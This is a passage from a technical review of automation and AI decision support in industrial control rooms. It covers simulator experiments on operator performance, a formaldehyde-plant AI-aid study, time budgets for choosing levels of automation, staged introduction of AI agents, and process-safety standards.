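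Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various readings were in the plant's current state. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and an experienced operator could answer many such questions from general knowledge. At Three Mile Island, an observer would have learned much less by asking the crew how important the relief valve was than by asking whether it was open. The objection is convincing about what the measure missed, but general knowledge alone would not explain why the scores rose with automation.

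The same critics thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings too quickly. In those ratings, the operators reported difficulties with the automation, but their measured performance did not decline, so they may have compensated with extra effort.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They had anticipated some of the criticisms in 2018, when they noted that the awareness measure had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 meta-analysis included few studies with real operators, and consider it an open question whether the trade-off applies in real workplaces.

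The debate has since shifted to what counts as an automation failure. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents to show how complicated automation failures are in practice. Under a broad definition, automation fails whenever it behaves differently from what the operator expects, even if it works as designed. Critics object that this definition counts too many things as failures. The practical solution in an experiment is to state exactly what stops working and what the operator can still rely on.

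The concept of situation awareness is also disputed. Some critics question its validity, citing findings that the usual measures correlate poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept and accuses the critics of cherry-picking. A control-room experiment can partly avoid this dispute by also measuring what awareness is supposed to improve, such as how soon a crew notices that the aid is wrong.

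### Why the nuclear crews might have done better

Working in crews may help operators when automation fails, because one operator can notice what another has missed and talking through a procedure keeps both of them informed. But the participants in the EDF experiment worked alone and also showed no significant loss of performance when automation failed, so crews can't explain that result.

The effect of expertise is harder to judge. Licensed operators know the plant well and practise faults in simulators, so they may quickly work out the plant's state after a period of watching. The EDF experiment could have helped test this, but Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe its participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another. The 2014 meta-analysis found no systematic difference between experiments that used experts and those that didn't, but only three used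 experts.

The difference between the conditions may also have been too small. Participants at EDF did not have to use the procedure system, and anyone who ignored it worked manually in every condition. This can't explain the Halden result, because crews' ratings of how well they cooperated with the automation differed strongly between conditions. But the Halden system automated only the procedure, so crews still had to watch the rest of the plant, whereas a student whose only task has been automated has little left to do.

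Eight crews are also too few to detect a moderate effect. Suppose more automation slows the average crew by 2 minutes, and the effect varies between crews with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. A comparison of two conditions with eight crews would find a significant difference only about 23% of the time. For a 4-minute average slowdown, the chance would be about 68%. Researchers would need about 34 crews for an 80% chance of detecting the 2-minute effect, and would probably have to recruit them from several plants. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that Halden experiments with similar methods have found the effects they expected. Those results show that such experiments can detect some effects, but not necessarily a 2-minute slowdown.

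Displays that show the operator what the machine is doing and why could reduce the harm automation does to operators' performance. Slides from NASA recommend such transparency to support situation awareness when a highly automated system fails. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display mattered, but drew no conclusion from so few experiments. The 2009 Halden study varied how transparent the automation was, so good displays may have helped some of its crews stay in the loop.

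The most convincing explanation for the Halden result is still that the aid never failed. On that reading, the experiment found no sign that a working procedure system makes crews worse at handling a fault in the plant. This is useful because most disturbances probably start in the plant and not in the aid. However, the result does not show how crews would perform when the aid recommends the wrong step.

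An AI adviser makes that gap more important. In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped completely, so operators knew they had to take over. A language model is more likely to continue with a plausible but wrong plan, so the operator first has to realise that it has failed. Experiments on AI support in control rooms are still rare, although one in a simulated formaldehyde plant has compared it with alarm and procedure support. A direct test of the trade-off would give licensed crews both correct and wrong AI advice at several degrees of automation and measure how long they take to notice when it is wrong.

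### Skill loss and simulator practice

The experiments in this dispute were too short to measure the loss of skill that Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An experienced operator who only monitors an automated process may no longer be experienced at running it. Automation also leaves operators the cases it can't handle, which are likely to be the hardest.

Some of the better evidence comes from a 2014 study in which Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental part of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, an operator who has monitored an automated system for years may still work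 the valves competently but be slow to diagnose a fault or choose a plan. Practice should therefore cover diagnosis and planning as well as the manual steps.

Simulator sessions usually train operators for faults in the plant, but they can also include faults in the automation. In a laboratory experiment with 24 participants and a simulated process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to failures of a diagnostic aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though they still sometimes followed wrong advice. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so their results may overstate the drawbacks of automation for operators who have had it.

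AI may make these sessions easier to prepare. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported on 6 October 2026 that GSE Solutions is adding Nuclearn's AI to its training simulators. Instructors will be able to describe a scenario in ordinary language, and the software will produce quizzes adapted to each trainee, explanations of the plant's physics and summaries of each session. The announcement includes no results and doesn't mention training for failures of the AI itself.

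A simulator can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of, and an hour of simulator practice may not maintain a skill for a year. A plant can measure how quickly the skill fades by having crews diagnose an unfamiliar fault without the automated aid at different intervals after their last practice. If crews who practised a month ago find the fault in 10 minutes and those who practised six months ago need 20, the plant can set the training interval according to how much time its operators would have before a trip.

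## Adding alarm, procedure and AI support in a simulated chemical plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares how well people handled three disturbances in a simulated formaldehyde plant under four levels of support, including AI advice. The team, from the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and other institutions, tested 92 participants, mostly chemical-engineering students. With the AI aid, participants were faster in the two easier disturbances, but they did not make significantly fewer errors in any of the three.

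### Four groups and three disturbances

The plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. The simulator has 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. Each participant trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then dealt with the disturbances in a fixed order, spending 15 to 18 minutes on each.

The researchers formed four groups of 23:

- The white-alarm group had procedures on paper and an alarm list entirely in white.
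- The coloured-alarm group had the same paper procedures, but red, orange and yellow showed each alarm's priority.
- The on-screen group had coloured alarms and read the procedures on a screen.
- The AI group had coloured alarms, on-screen procedures and a box with suggestions from the AI aid.

Amazu and colleagues call the colouring "alarm rationalization" and expected it to filter out non-critical alarms. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes two alarm lists that differ only in their colours. The experiment therefore tested the benefit of visible priorities but not of removing useless alarms, which is the larger part of rationalisation in a real plant.

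Two of the disturbances affect the methanol tank, where nitrogen has to replace the liquid that a pump draws out. In the *pressure-control failure*, the automatic control fails and nitrogen stops flowing. The participant has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow before low pressure shuts down the plant or makes the tank implode. In the *nitrogen-supply failure*, the participant has to switch to a backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the participant also has to slow the pump.

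The *cooling failure* is the hardest disturbance and causes an alarm flood. Nobody can repair the fault from the control room, so the participant has to call a supervisor, who sends a field operator, and then keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

### How the AI aid worked

The aid combined reinforcement learning with a probability model of the plant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, call this model a dynamic influence diagram. It is a Bayesian network that also includes the operator's possible actions and a measure of how bad each outcome would be. The model repeats this structure for each of the next ten minutes.

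For detection, the model identifies observations that do not fit together. It compares the product of their separate probabilities with the probability that they occur together. Suppose the nitrogen control is in automatic 95% of the time and the flow is low 4% of the time, mostly because someone has set it low by hand. The product is 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8%. If the two occur together only 0.2% of the time, the product is 19 times that probability, and the model flags a conflict.

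For diagnosis, the model adds a possible fault to the observations and repeats the comparison. If a controller fault has a probability of 0.2%, the product falls to 0.0076%. The probability of seeing the fault and both observations together might be 0.18%, because a controller fault nearly always causes low flow. The product is now smaller than this joint probability, so the fault explains the conflict. In the nitrogen-supply failure, the aid also first diagnoses a controller fault, then changes its diagnosis to a failed supply when the conflict persists at the next check, 10 seconds later.

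The aid plans by looking for the actions with the lowest expected cost. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If one nitrogen setting left a 2% chance of an explosion and another left 0.1%, their expected costs would be $20,000 and $1,000, so the aid would recommend the second. The model works with ranges because exact values would make its probability tables too large. In the pressure-control failure, it recommended a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and a reinforcement-learning agent narrowed this to 5.6. The software ignores the agent's number if it falls outside the model's range.

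According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the aid gave the root cause of a predicted failure even before the alarm, along with the exact value to set. The participant then had to enter that value by hand. The aid's profile was roughly:

- detection: autonomous
- diagnosis: autonomous
- planning: by consent
- execution: manual

The AI support therefore chose a response as well as a cause. Under the trade-off hypothesis, operators should start to lose awareness at this point. The support was also less complete for the cooling failure. The researchers considered it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a smaller model for that disturbance alone.

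### Coloured alarms and on-screen procedures

Amazu and colleagues analysed 87 participants, with 21 to 23 in each group. The table lists the main significant differences between each group and the group with one fewer addition.

| Addition | Pressure-control failure | Nitrogen-supply failure | Cooling failure, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured alarms | Fewer alarms, more of them acknowledged | None | Fewer errors, longer survival, more alarms acknowledged and silenced |
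| On-screen procedures | Shorter response time | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer optimal ones | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI aid | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened | Faster reaction, response and recovery, fewer alarms, less serious consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

Colours lowered the error rate in the cooling failure (p = 0.034), where an error meant letting the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm. With colours, participants also prevented overheating for longer (p = 0.002). This measure is survival time, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so longer is better, but the paper lists it under response time and treats the longer times as a drawback.

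Coloured alarms did not significantly change the error rate in the two tank disturbances, which had few alarms to sort. In the alarm flood, participants rated how much help they got in telling priorities apart at an average of 2.2 with white alarms and 4.1 with coloured ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The paper also reports that the coloured-alarm group's settings were less accurate in the cooling failure (p = 0.008). This result is hard to interpret because the paper measures accuracy as squared error, where lower is better, yet its summary table marks this group's value as lower. The researchers also replaced six missing values with zero, which would count as a perfect setting if they entered it as the error.

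On-screen procedures shortened the response time in the pressure-control failure (p = 0.029), probably because participants found the right page sooner. They did not significantly change the error rate in any disturbance. The paper is inconsistent about whether the on-screen group had more or fewer alarms in the pressure-control failure, but the difference was not significant.

### Faster with the AI aid, but no fewer errors

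The clearest result of the experiment was that the AI group was faster. The researchers timed participants from the start of the fault, and the aid could warn them before the alarm, so some of the gain came from noticing the fault earlier. The experiment can't show how much the diagnosis or the recommended setting added, because the same group received all three kinds of help. The AI group also had better overall performance grades in the tank disturbances, but the researchers based these on recovery time, so they are not separate evidence.

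The error rate did not differ significantly between the AI group and the on-screen group in the pressure-control failure (p = 1), the nitrogen-supply failure (p = 1) or the cooling failure (p = 0.176). In the pressure-control failure, nearly everyone succeeded with or without the aid, so it could hardly have reduced errors. In the cooling failure, it could have reduced errors substantially, but the AI group's survival time was, if anything, shorter (p = 0.06).

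Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. The models rank the groups very differently for the cooling failure.

| Model | White alarms | Coloured alarms | On-screen procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The logistic regression seems to code the groups as the numbers 1 to 4, with a single coefficient. Each addition then shifts the odds in the same direction, so the model can hardly show that colours helped and the AI aid did not. The Bayesian network does not have this restriction, and the researchers used it to conclude that coloured alarms with paper procedures worked best in the alarm flood.

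That conclusion is also shaky. With 21 people in a group, 36% and 31% differ by about one person, but the direct test of the error rates gave p = 0.176, which implies a gap of four or five people. At least one of these figures must misrepresent how many participants failed. The paper's comparison of on-screen with paper procedures found no significant difference in errors either (p = 0.555).

### Workload and situation awareness

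Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, to compare 48 participants with and without the aid. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but those with the aid reported less frustration. Their heart rates were also lower, although the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.09 in another). They conclude that the aid noticeably reduced workload, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

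Participants' ratings of their own situation awareness showed no difference between groups. But the AI group scored lower on SPAM, a measure of situation awareness in which researchers asked questions while the simulation was running and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

Part of that gap may come from differences in the questions. Participants without the aid had to say which alarm to check first and why it had gone off, while those with the aid had to say what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the timing also differed, with the first question coming as early as the second minute for the AI group and around the sixth for many others.

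However, everyone got the same last question, which asked what would change in the plant after the participant's action and why. The AI group appears to have scored lower on this one too, which fits the memory-based explanation for the trade-off. This is more worrying than a lower score on the first question, because an operator who can't predict the effect of an action has no way to notice that it isn't working.

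### How participants used the aid

Participants who had the AI aid did not always follow it. Several did not notice its suggestions immediately, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the aid only when short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the aid. The AI group's results therefore measure the effect of making an aid available, which may be smaller than the effect of using it consistently.

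The cooling failure gave participants another reason to distrust the aid. The aid first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which could not work because the manual control had failed too. It suggested calling the supervisor only after that. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but they all kept attending to other alarms too. Hiding those alarms could have prevented this, but a better recommendation might not have.

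Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators first rely on their own judgement and that an aid not display its suggestions immediately. But a delay would lose the early warning that probably explains much of the gain in speed. The aid could instead announce the abnormal reading at once and hold back the diagnosis and the recommended setting until the operator asks for them.

### How far to trust the results

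Each comparison of two groups involved more than 30 statistical tests, and the paper reports no correction for multiple testing. If an addition had no effect, one or two of 31 tests would still be significant on average. On-screen procedures produced three significant results, not many more than expected by chance. Coloured alarms produced seven, but several of these came from tests of nearly the same thing.

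A strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0016. The lower error rate with coloured alarms doesn't meet that threshold, but the AI group's faster reaction and recovery times in the tank disturbances do. The speed gain is therefore well supported for these participants, while the benefit of coloured alarms is plausible but needs to be replicated.

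The lack of a significant effect on errors is only weak evidence that the AI aid made no difference. With 21 people in each group, a test would usually fail to detect even a rise in the success rate from 36% to 60%. Participants may also have been tired when the cooling failure occurred, because it always came last.

The participants' inexperience could distort the results in either direction. The expert system for turbine faults in the 1980s helped novices but did not make experienced technicians faster, so the formaldehyde aid might save professionals less time. But professionals might benefit more from it in an alarm flood, because they would not be learning the plant at the same time.

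In an earlier experiment, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022) put 11 qualified operators in a high-fidelity simulator. They tested three alarm setups (no alarm management, rationalised alarms, and smart alarms that depend on the plant's state), each with and without automation. The trade magazine Chemical Processing describes what appears to be the same study, in which operators ran the finishing side of an ethylene plant.

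Simonson and colleagues measured workload and how much material the plant burned off in its flare. Flaring is a useful measure because it reflects the material lost during a disturbance even when the operator eventually brings it under control, which would count as a success in an error rate. Varying alarms and automation separately can also show whether automation adds anything once the alarms are good. The formaldehyde experiment can't show this because nobody had the AI aid with white alarms or paper procedures. But 11 operators are too few to detect small effects reliably.

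The formaldehyde experiment did not test a deliberately wrong aid. The researchers had built the aid's model for the same three disturbances they used in the test. Its early mistakes in the nitrogen-supply and cooling failures were steps towards the right answer, and participants could always go back to the procedures. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people do when an aid confidently recommends a harmful setting. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists acceptance of a recommendation among the variables the simulator recorded, so a repeat with some wrong recommendations could use the same variable to measure whether participants accept them.

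## Choosing a level for each stage

The experiments with operators do not point to a single level that suits every plant, so engineers have to choose levels for each plant and sometimes for each kind of fault. They can propose a level for each stage, look for reasons to reject it, and revise. In a control room, the most decisive reason is often that the operator would not have time to do their part.

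### The selection method

Parasuraman and colleagues built a selection method into their four-stage model. Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, lists the method's criteria, and an engineer can apply them in this order:

1. Propose a level for each of the four stages.
2. Estimate how the proposal would affect the operators' mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. These are the primary criteria.
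3. Change any level that fails.
4. Test the revised proposal against the secondary criteria, which include the reliability of the automation, the risks of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system fits in with existing equipment.
5. Revise again, and repeat the human-performance test if a level has changed.

In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, a reflux pump returns liquid to the top of the distillation column. For this pump, an engineer might first propose that an AI agent detect and diagnose faults autonomously, then plan and act by consent, with one approval covering both the plan and its execution.

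Autonomous diagnosis keeps the operator's workload low, but he may lose awareness because he only reads the diagnosis. He may also become complacent if nearly every proposal is right. Skill loss matters little for starting a pump, which is easy, but matters more for diagnosing unusual faults. The engineer might therefore keep autonomous diagnosis for a stopped pump, where the motor signal is usually enough. For everything else, the engineer might lower diagnosis to shared operation, where the agent lists causes and the operator chooses among them.

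The secondary criteria favour more automation for this action. Starting a healthy standby pump by mistake does little harm, and the operator can stop it, so the agent doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Changing the level target of a leaking drum is riskier because a mistake there brought the plant to a stop sooner.

The method doesn't specify how much loss of skill is acceptable in return for a lower workload. *Designing automation for human use* also reviews quantitative models and calls on researchers to combine them with these qualitative criteria. The criteria don't list the time available as a separate item, although simple arithmetic can show whether a level is feasible in that time.

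### A time budget for the reflux pump

In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, the reflux pump fails at 10 minutes, and without intervention the plant trips at 16.9. That leaves 6.9 minutes for the whole response. The time left for a person to approve an action is

time from fault to trip − detection − the machine's decision

The statistical monitor took 2.0 minutes to confirm this fault in a separate test. With GPT-5 nano and the digital twin, a decision took 118 seconds on average, which would leave about 2.9 minutes for approval before the trip. With Qwen3 8B and the same check, the average was 336 seconds. Detection and decision would then take 7.6 minutes in total, so the proposal would reach the operator about 40 seconds after the trip.

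These figures depend on several assumptions:

- *Average times.* The averages cover all the decisions in a campaign, not just those about pumps. In the campaign with repeated decisions, the twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions, so the time needed probably varies a lot with the number of attempts.
- *Particular hardware.* Simulation took up about 117 of the 147 minutes that GPT-5 nano's decisions with the twin lasted in total. A simulator ten times as fast would cut the average decision to about half a minute.
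- *A stopped clock.* The simulated plant stood still during each decision. A real plant would keep changing, so a two-minute forecast would start from readings that were two minutes old by the time it finished.
- *Statistical detection.* The 2.0 minutes apply to the monitor that uses T² and Q. A direct signal that the pump has stopped could arrive within seconds and give the operator most of those two minutes back.

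The 2.9 minutes also have to cover the time the standby pump needs to restore the flow. If that takes half a minute, the operator has 2.4 minutes to notice the proposal, read it and decide. An aid may not speed up the decision, since the U.S. Air Force lists longer decision times, often without the desired gain in accuracy, among the problems with decision aids. Engineers should therefore time the approvals in a simulator, with the aid on the screen and the operator busy with something else.

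If one operator in five takes longer than 2.4 minutes, operation by consent would let the plant trip in one of every five reflux-pump failures, even if every proposal was right. Operation by exception is the better level for execution. The machine starts the standby pump by itself, but it needs approval for any other action, or to start the standby when the maintenance log lists it as unavailable. If the flow doesn't recover within a minute, the machine calls the operator. It can also skip the twin, because two minutes of simulation is too long for checking an action that is so easy to reverse.

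A veto window would be another way to make the pump start when nobody answers. In the Airbus framework of Ruscio and colleagues, a system at this level must give the operator adequate time to object, and the designers should specify what happens after a veto. Here, the system might cut the feed instead. But a two-minute window would use up most of the available time to guard against an unnecessary pump start.

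### A slow fault and one with no known recovery

The same calculation gives different answers for other faults in the plant. The table uses the 118-second decision time for every fault, and all times are in minutes.

| Fault | From fault to trip | Detection | Left for a person | Suggested level for execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump stops | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | By exception |
| Hydrogen vent loses capacity | 167.8 | 8.5 | 157 | By consent |
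| Condenser loses most of its cooling | 13.2 | 1.5 | 9.7 | Manual for attempts at recovery, by exception for an orderly shutdown |

When the vent loses capacity, even Qwen's slower decision would leave more than two and a half hours for a field operator to inspect the vent and for somebody to compare the pressure reading with an independent gauge. The comparison is valuable because the agents sometimes confused a restricted vent with a faulty pressure sensor. Waiting carries little risk, while hasty changes can upset the column, as they did with two of the agents.

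The operator shouldn't have to consent to every small adjustment. An agent that proposes a change every five minutes would ask about 30 times in 157 minutes, and the operator would soon approve the changes without reading them. The operator could instead approve a range, such as a feed between 80% and 100% for the next hour, and the agent would have to ask again before going outside that range.

No single action tested was enough to handle the condenser fault, so the agent should call the operator as soon as it suspects this fault, without first spending two minutes looking for a plan. If an orderly shutdown takes six minutes to make the plant safe, the operator has 13.2 − 1.5 − 6 = 5.7 minutes to find something better, perhaps a combination of actions. If the operator hasn't answered by then, the machine starts the shutdown. In the scenario where the reflux pump also fails and the drum leaks,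 the plant trips after 9.3 minutes, which leaves the operator less than two minutes.

A separate level of automation for every fault would be hard to remember. After a single pump failure, this plant trips in 6.9, 12.4, 38.7 or 71.1 minutes, depending on the pump. If the feed pump fails, the operator has 71.1 minutes, which is plenty of time to approve starting its standby. But if only some standby pumps start automatically, an operator may forget which ones and wait for a pump that needs approval. It seems better to start them all automatically, even though this is a little more automation than the slower failures need.

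### Fixed, operator-selected and adaptive levels

A level can also change during a shift. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley treats when to automate as a separate design choice from which function to automate and at what level. The level can stay fixed, the operator can select it (adaptable automation), or the machine can change it in response to events (adaptive automation).

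Fixed levels are the easiest to learn, because the operator always knows whether they or the automation should act. But a level chosen for a quiet night may leave the operator with too much to do in an alarm flood. Much of the evidence in the dispute over the lumberjack effect comes from comparisons of fixed levels.

With adaptable automation, the operator chooses the level. He might let the machine handle pump changeovers while he deals with a leak, then take them back for practice. Jürgen Sauer, Chung-Shan Kao and David Wastell (2012) compared operator-selected levels with two kinds of adaptive automation in *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress*. Their 36 participants ran a simulated process, partly under loud noise. No option clearly gave better performance, but participants who chose the level themselves managed the system more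 actively and felt more confident. But an operator may be too busy to change the level when he most needs help.

Adaptive automation removes that task. The NRC's review found that it generally improved task performance, operators' understanding of the automation, and their ability to recognise failures and recover, although the NRC describes the research as limited. In Sauer and colleagues' experiment, however, participants reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when the level depended on their own measured performance. Operators may well find it stressful to see the machine take over because they are doing badly.

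How the level changes also matters. In one set of laboratory experiments, people made fewer mode errors when the machine involved them in a transfer of control than when it transferred the task on its own. Changing the level only after evidence of a continuing change in performance also worked better than changing it whenever performance crossed a fixed threshold. Alarms chatter for the same reason, because a signal keeps crossing a fixed threshold. A plant could apply the remedy used for alarms by raising the level of automation at ten alarms in ten minutes and offering control back only after the rate has stayed below five in ten minutes for a while.

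Adaptive automation gives the machine more authority when the operator is overloaded, but in a plant this is often when conditions are unusual and the machine's diagnosis is least reliable. The extra authority should therefore cover only tasks that remain predictable during an upset. Starting standby pumps is usually predictable enough, but choosing a response to an unknown fault is not.

Ruscio and colleagues apply this kind of selective increase to the airport Arrival Manager. In heavy traffic, the tool would keep the same levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information. But it would give instructions that the controller can veto, instead of advice that the controller must approve, and it would also send aircraft their arrival times while the controller monitors.

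### Introducing an agent in steps

Choosing a level means predicting how the agent and the crew will perform. A plant can test that prediction by starting with an agent that has no influence and adding authority in steps. At the Fadhili gas plant, engineers introduced the learned controllers one part of the unit at a time. The table applies the same gradual approach to authority. Its numbers are illustrative, and a plant would set its own according to how serious a mistake would be.

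| Step | What the agent does | Move up when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records its proposals where the crew can't see them | It handles 299 varied test disturbances without a harmful proposal, and makes no unnecessary proposal in 90 days | It is already at the lowest step |
| Advice | Shows its proposals, which the operator carries out by hand | Crews in a simulator reject at least nine in ten deliberately wrong proposals | Two of the last 20 proposals were wrong |
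| Consent | Carries out a proposal after approval | Reviewers agree with the last 100 approvals of one type of action, and some approvals came too late | Crews approve a wrong proposal that a check of the screen would have exposed |
| Limited autonomy | Performs that type of action by itself | The plant considers each further type of action separately | It does harm once, or crews become too slow at doing the task by hand |

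If the agent makes no harmful proposals in 299 independent trials, the plant can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful proposals is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A plant with two disturbances a month would need more than 12 years to collect 299 trials, so most of them have to come from a simulator or from recorded disturbances. The trials also have to vary, because repeating the same pump failure 299 times would test little more than running it once.

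Silent running is best at measuring the opposite error, in which the agent interferes with a healthy plant, as Alhazmi's agents often did. Quiet hours are plentiful, so this test is quick. If the agent makes no unnecessary proposals in 90 days, the plant's staff can be about 95% confident that it averages fewer than one a month.

Silent running can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the agent's proposal during a real disturbance, because the crew's own actions change the plant. Engineers have to estimate that on a digital twin. Silent running also can't show how operators react to the agent, so the next step tests whether they reject bad advice.

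A plant should move from consent to limited autonomy only if the automation has a good record and operators sometimes approve its actions too late. A good record shows that more automation may be safe, but if operators always approve in time, removing the approval gains little and gives up a check.

Moving back should take much less evidence than moving up. If the true error rate were 1%, two or more errors in 20 proposals would occur less than 2% of the time, so seeing them is good reason to doubt the rate. A new version of the language model should also return the agent to silent running, even if the supplier calls the change minor, because the old record describes a different model's performance. Engineers can replay the stored disturbances within days, so the agent can regain its authority faster than it first gained it.

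### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Some critics think levels of automation are the wrong concept to start from. Sheridan, who published the ten-level scale with Verplank, has said that levels were never meant as a prescription for designing automation (Canellas and Haga, 2020). A 2012 US Defense Science Board report, cited in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), found levels unproductive as a basis for planning development.

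Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats automation and human control as two dimensions and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. In the cooling example, an automatic changeover could give the operator more control if it lets them choose the duty pump in advance, see the next step and stop the sequence at any point.

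He accepts that some tasks, such as inflating an airbag, leave no time for human control. The reflux pump is close to that case. With 2.9 minutes left, requiring approval reduces the chance of saving the plant, so there is a trade-off between human control and automation. The restricted vent involves no such trade-off, because the operator has time to supervise a highly automated search for a plan.

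Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and pilots weren't trained to override it. Operators' training should therefore cover even an autonomous pump changeover. Excessive human control is also dangerous, so aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear detects the ground.

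### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object that a level describes how much each side does but not how the two depend on each other. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they propose interdependence analysis, in which the designer divides the work into small tasks and asks who can do each one alone, who can do it only unreliably or with help, and who can't do it at all. The designer then asks whether somebody else could make the result more reliable or efficient, and uses the answers to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other's work.

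The table applies a simplified version to the broken coupling on pump A.

| Task | AI agent | Desk operator | Field operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the falling flow | Can do it | Can do it, but may miss it | Can't do it from elsewhere in the plant | A warning next to the flow trend |
| Distinguish the broken coupling from a clogged strainer | Can't do it with the present instruments | Can't do it from the desk | Can do it at the pump | A way for the agent to request the check and receive the answer |
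| Find out whether pump B is usable | Can do it if the maintenance log is current | Can phone the electrician | Can look at the motor | The time of the last log entry |
| Start pump B and open its discharge valve | Can do it in seconds | Can do it, but may forget a step | Can help if a valve sticks | A display of the next step and a stop button |
| Confirm that cooling has returned | Can do it if the sensors work | Can compare flow with temperature | Can check that the shaft is turning | A time limit, after which the agent calls for help |

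A profile of levels would miss the problem in the second row. The agent and the desk operator see the same readings, which can't distinguish the two causes, so setting diagnosis to "autonomous" or "manual" would not help. Both depend on the field operator, so it would be more useful to add a quick way to get her report into the system, or a pressure sensor between the strainer and the pump.

Interdependence analysis also has limits. Covering five tasks for each of ten faults already takes a table of 50 rows, and most of the entries are engineers' judgements. The table shows that the agent and the operator can each start pump B, but not whether the agent should wait for approval, which depends on the time budget and the consequences of a mistake.

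Van Tuijn describes another alternative, Team Design Patterns, which are diagrams of the roles, responsibilities and coordination in a team of people and machines. They could show how the request for a field check moves from the agent to the field operator and back. Some researchers in air traffic control would divide the work by case, letting the machine handle certain flights entirely while the controller handles the rest. This avoids splitting authority over a single flight. Dividing the work this way would be harder in a plant, where a change to the reactor soon affects the column.

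The critics also disagree with one another. Johnson and colleagues treat the machine as a partner in joint work, while Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should just support people. Jamieson and Skraaning object on more empirical grounds that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Defenders of levels reply that designers still have to decide who does what. Ruscio and colleagues argue that engineers must map the functions before they can design an interface, and that levels give people from different professions a common vocabulary. They accept many of the criticisms, including that levels can encourage a choice between human and machine when the two need to work together. They also note that automating an action can create a new supervision task that the original allocation left out. Their framework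 adds a decision tree with questions to guide the choice, though they were still validating it in 2024. Wickens would also refine the underlying model, not abandon it.

For the pump, the operator has to know the level before a fault occurs, because it determines whether the machine will wait for him. The designer can use the interdependence table to see what information has to pass between the operator and the machine. A plant that specifies only the level could install an agent that has the right authority but no way to learn what the field operator found.

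## What safety standards and law require

Engineers choosing levels of automation for a plant must also satisfy safety standards, regulators and, in the European Union, a law on AI. Most of these rules do not mention the four stages. They generally become stricter when software starts to recommend a particular action or send commands, but the exact threshold differs from one set of rules to another.

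### Process safety: IEC 61511

IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. It isn't a law, but regulators such as HSE treat it as good practice, so a plant that uses another method has to show that the method is at least as safe.

To apply the standard, engineers estimate how often a hazard would arise and how much each protection layer reduces that frequency. Suppose a vessel loses its cooling once in 10 years, and the company will accept a rupture at most once in 10,000 years. The protection layers together must then reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000. If the operator's response to the high-temperature alarm counts for a factor of 10, the automatic trip must provide the remaining factor of 100, so it can fail at most once in 100 demands. Without the operator's response, the trip would have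 to provide the full factor of 1,000, and the plant would probably need duplicate sensors and valves or more frequent tests.

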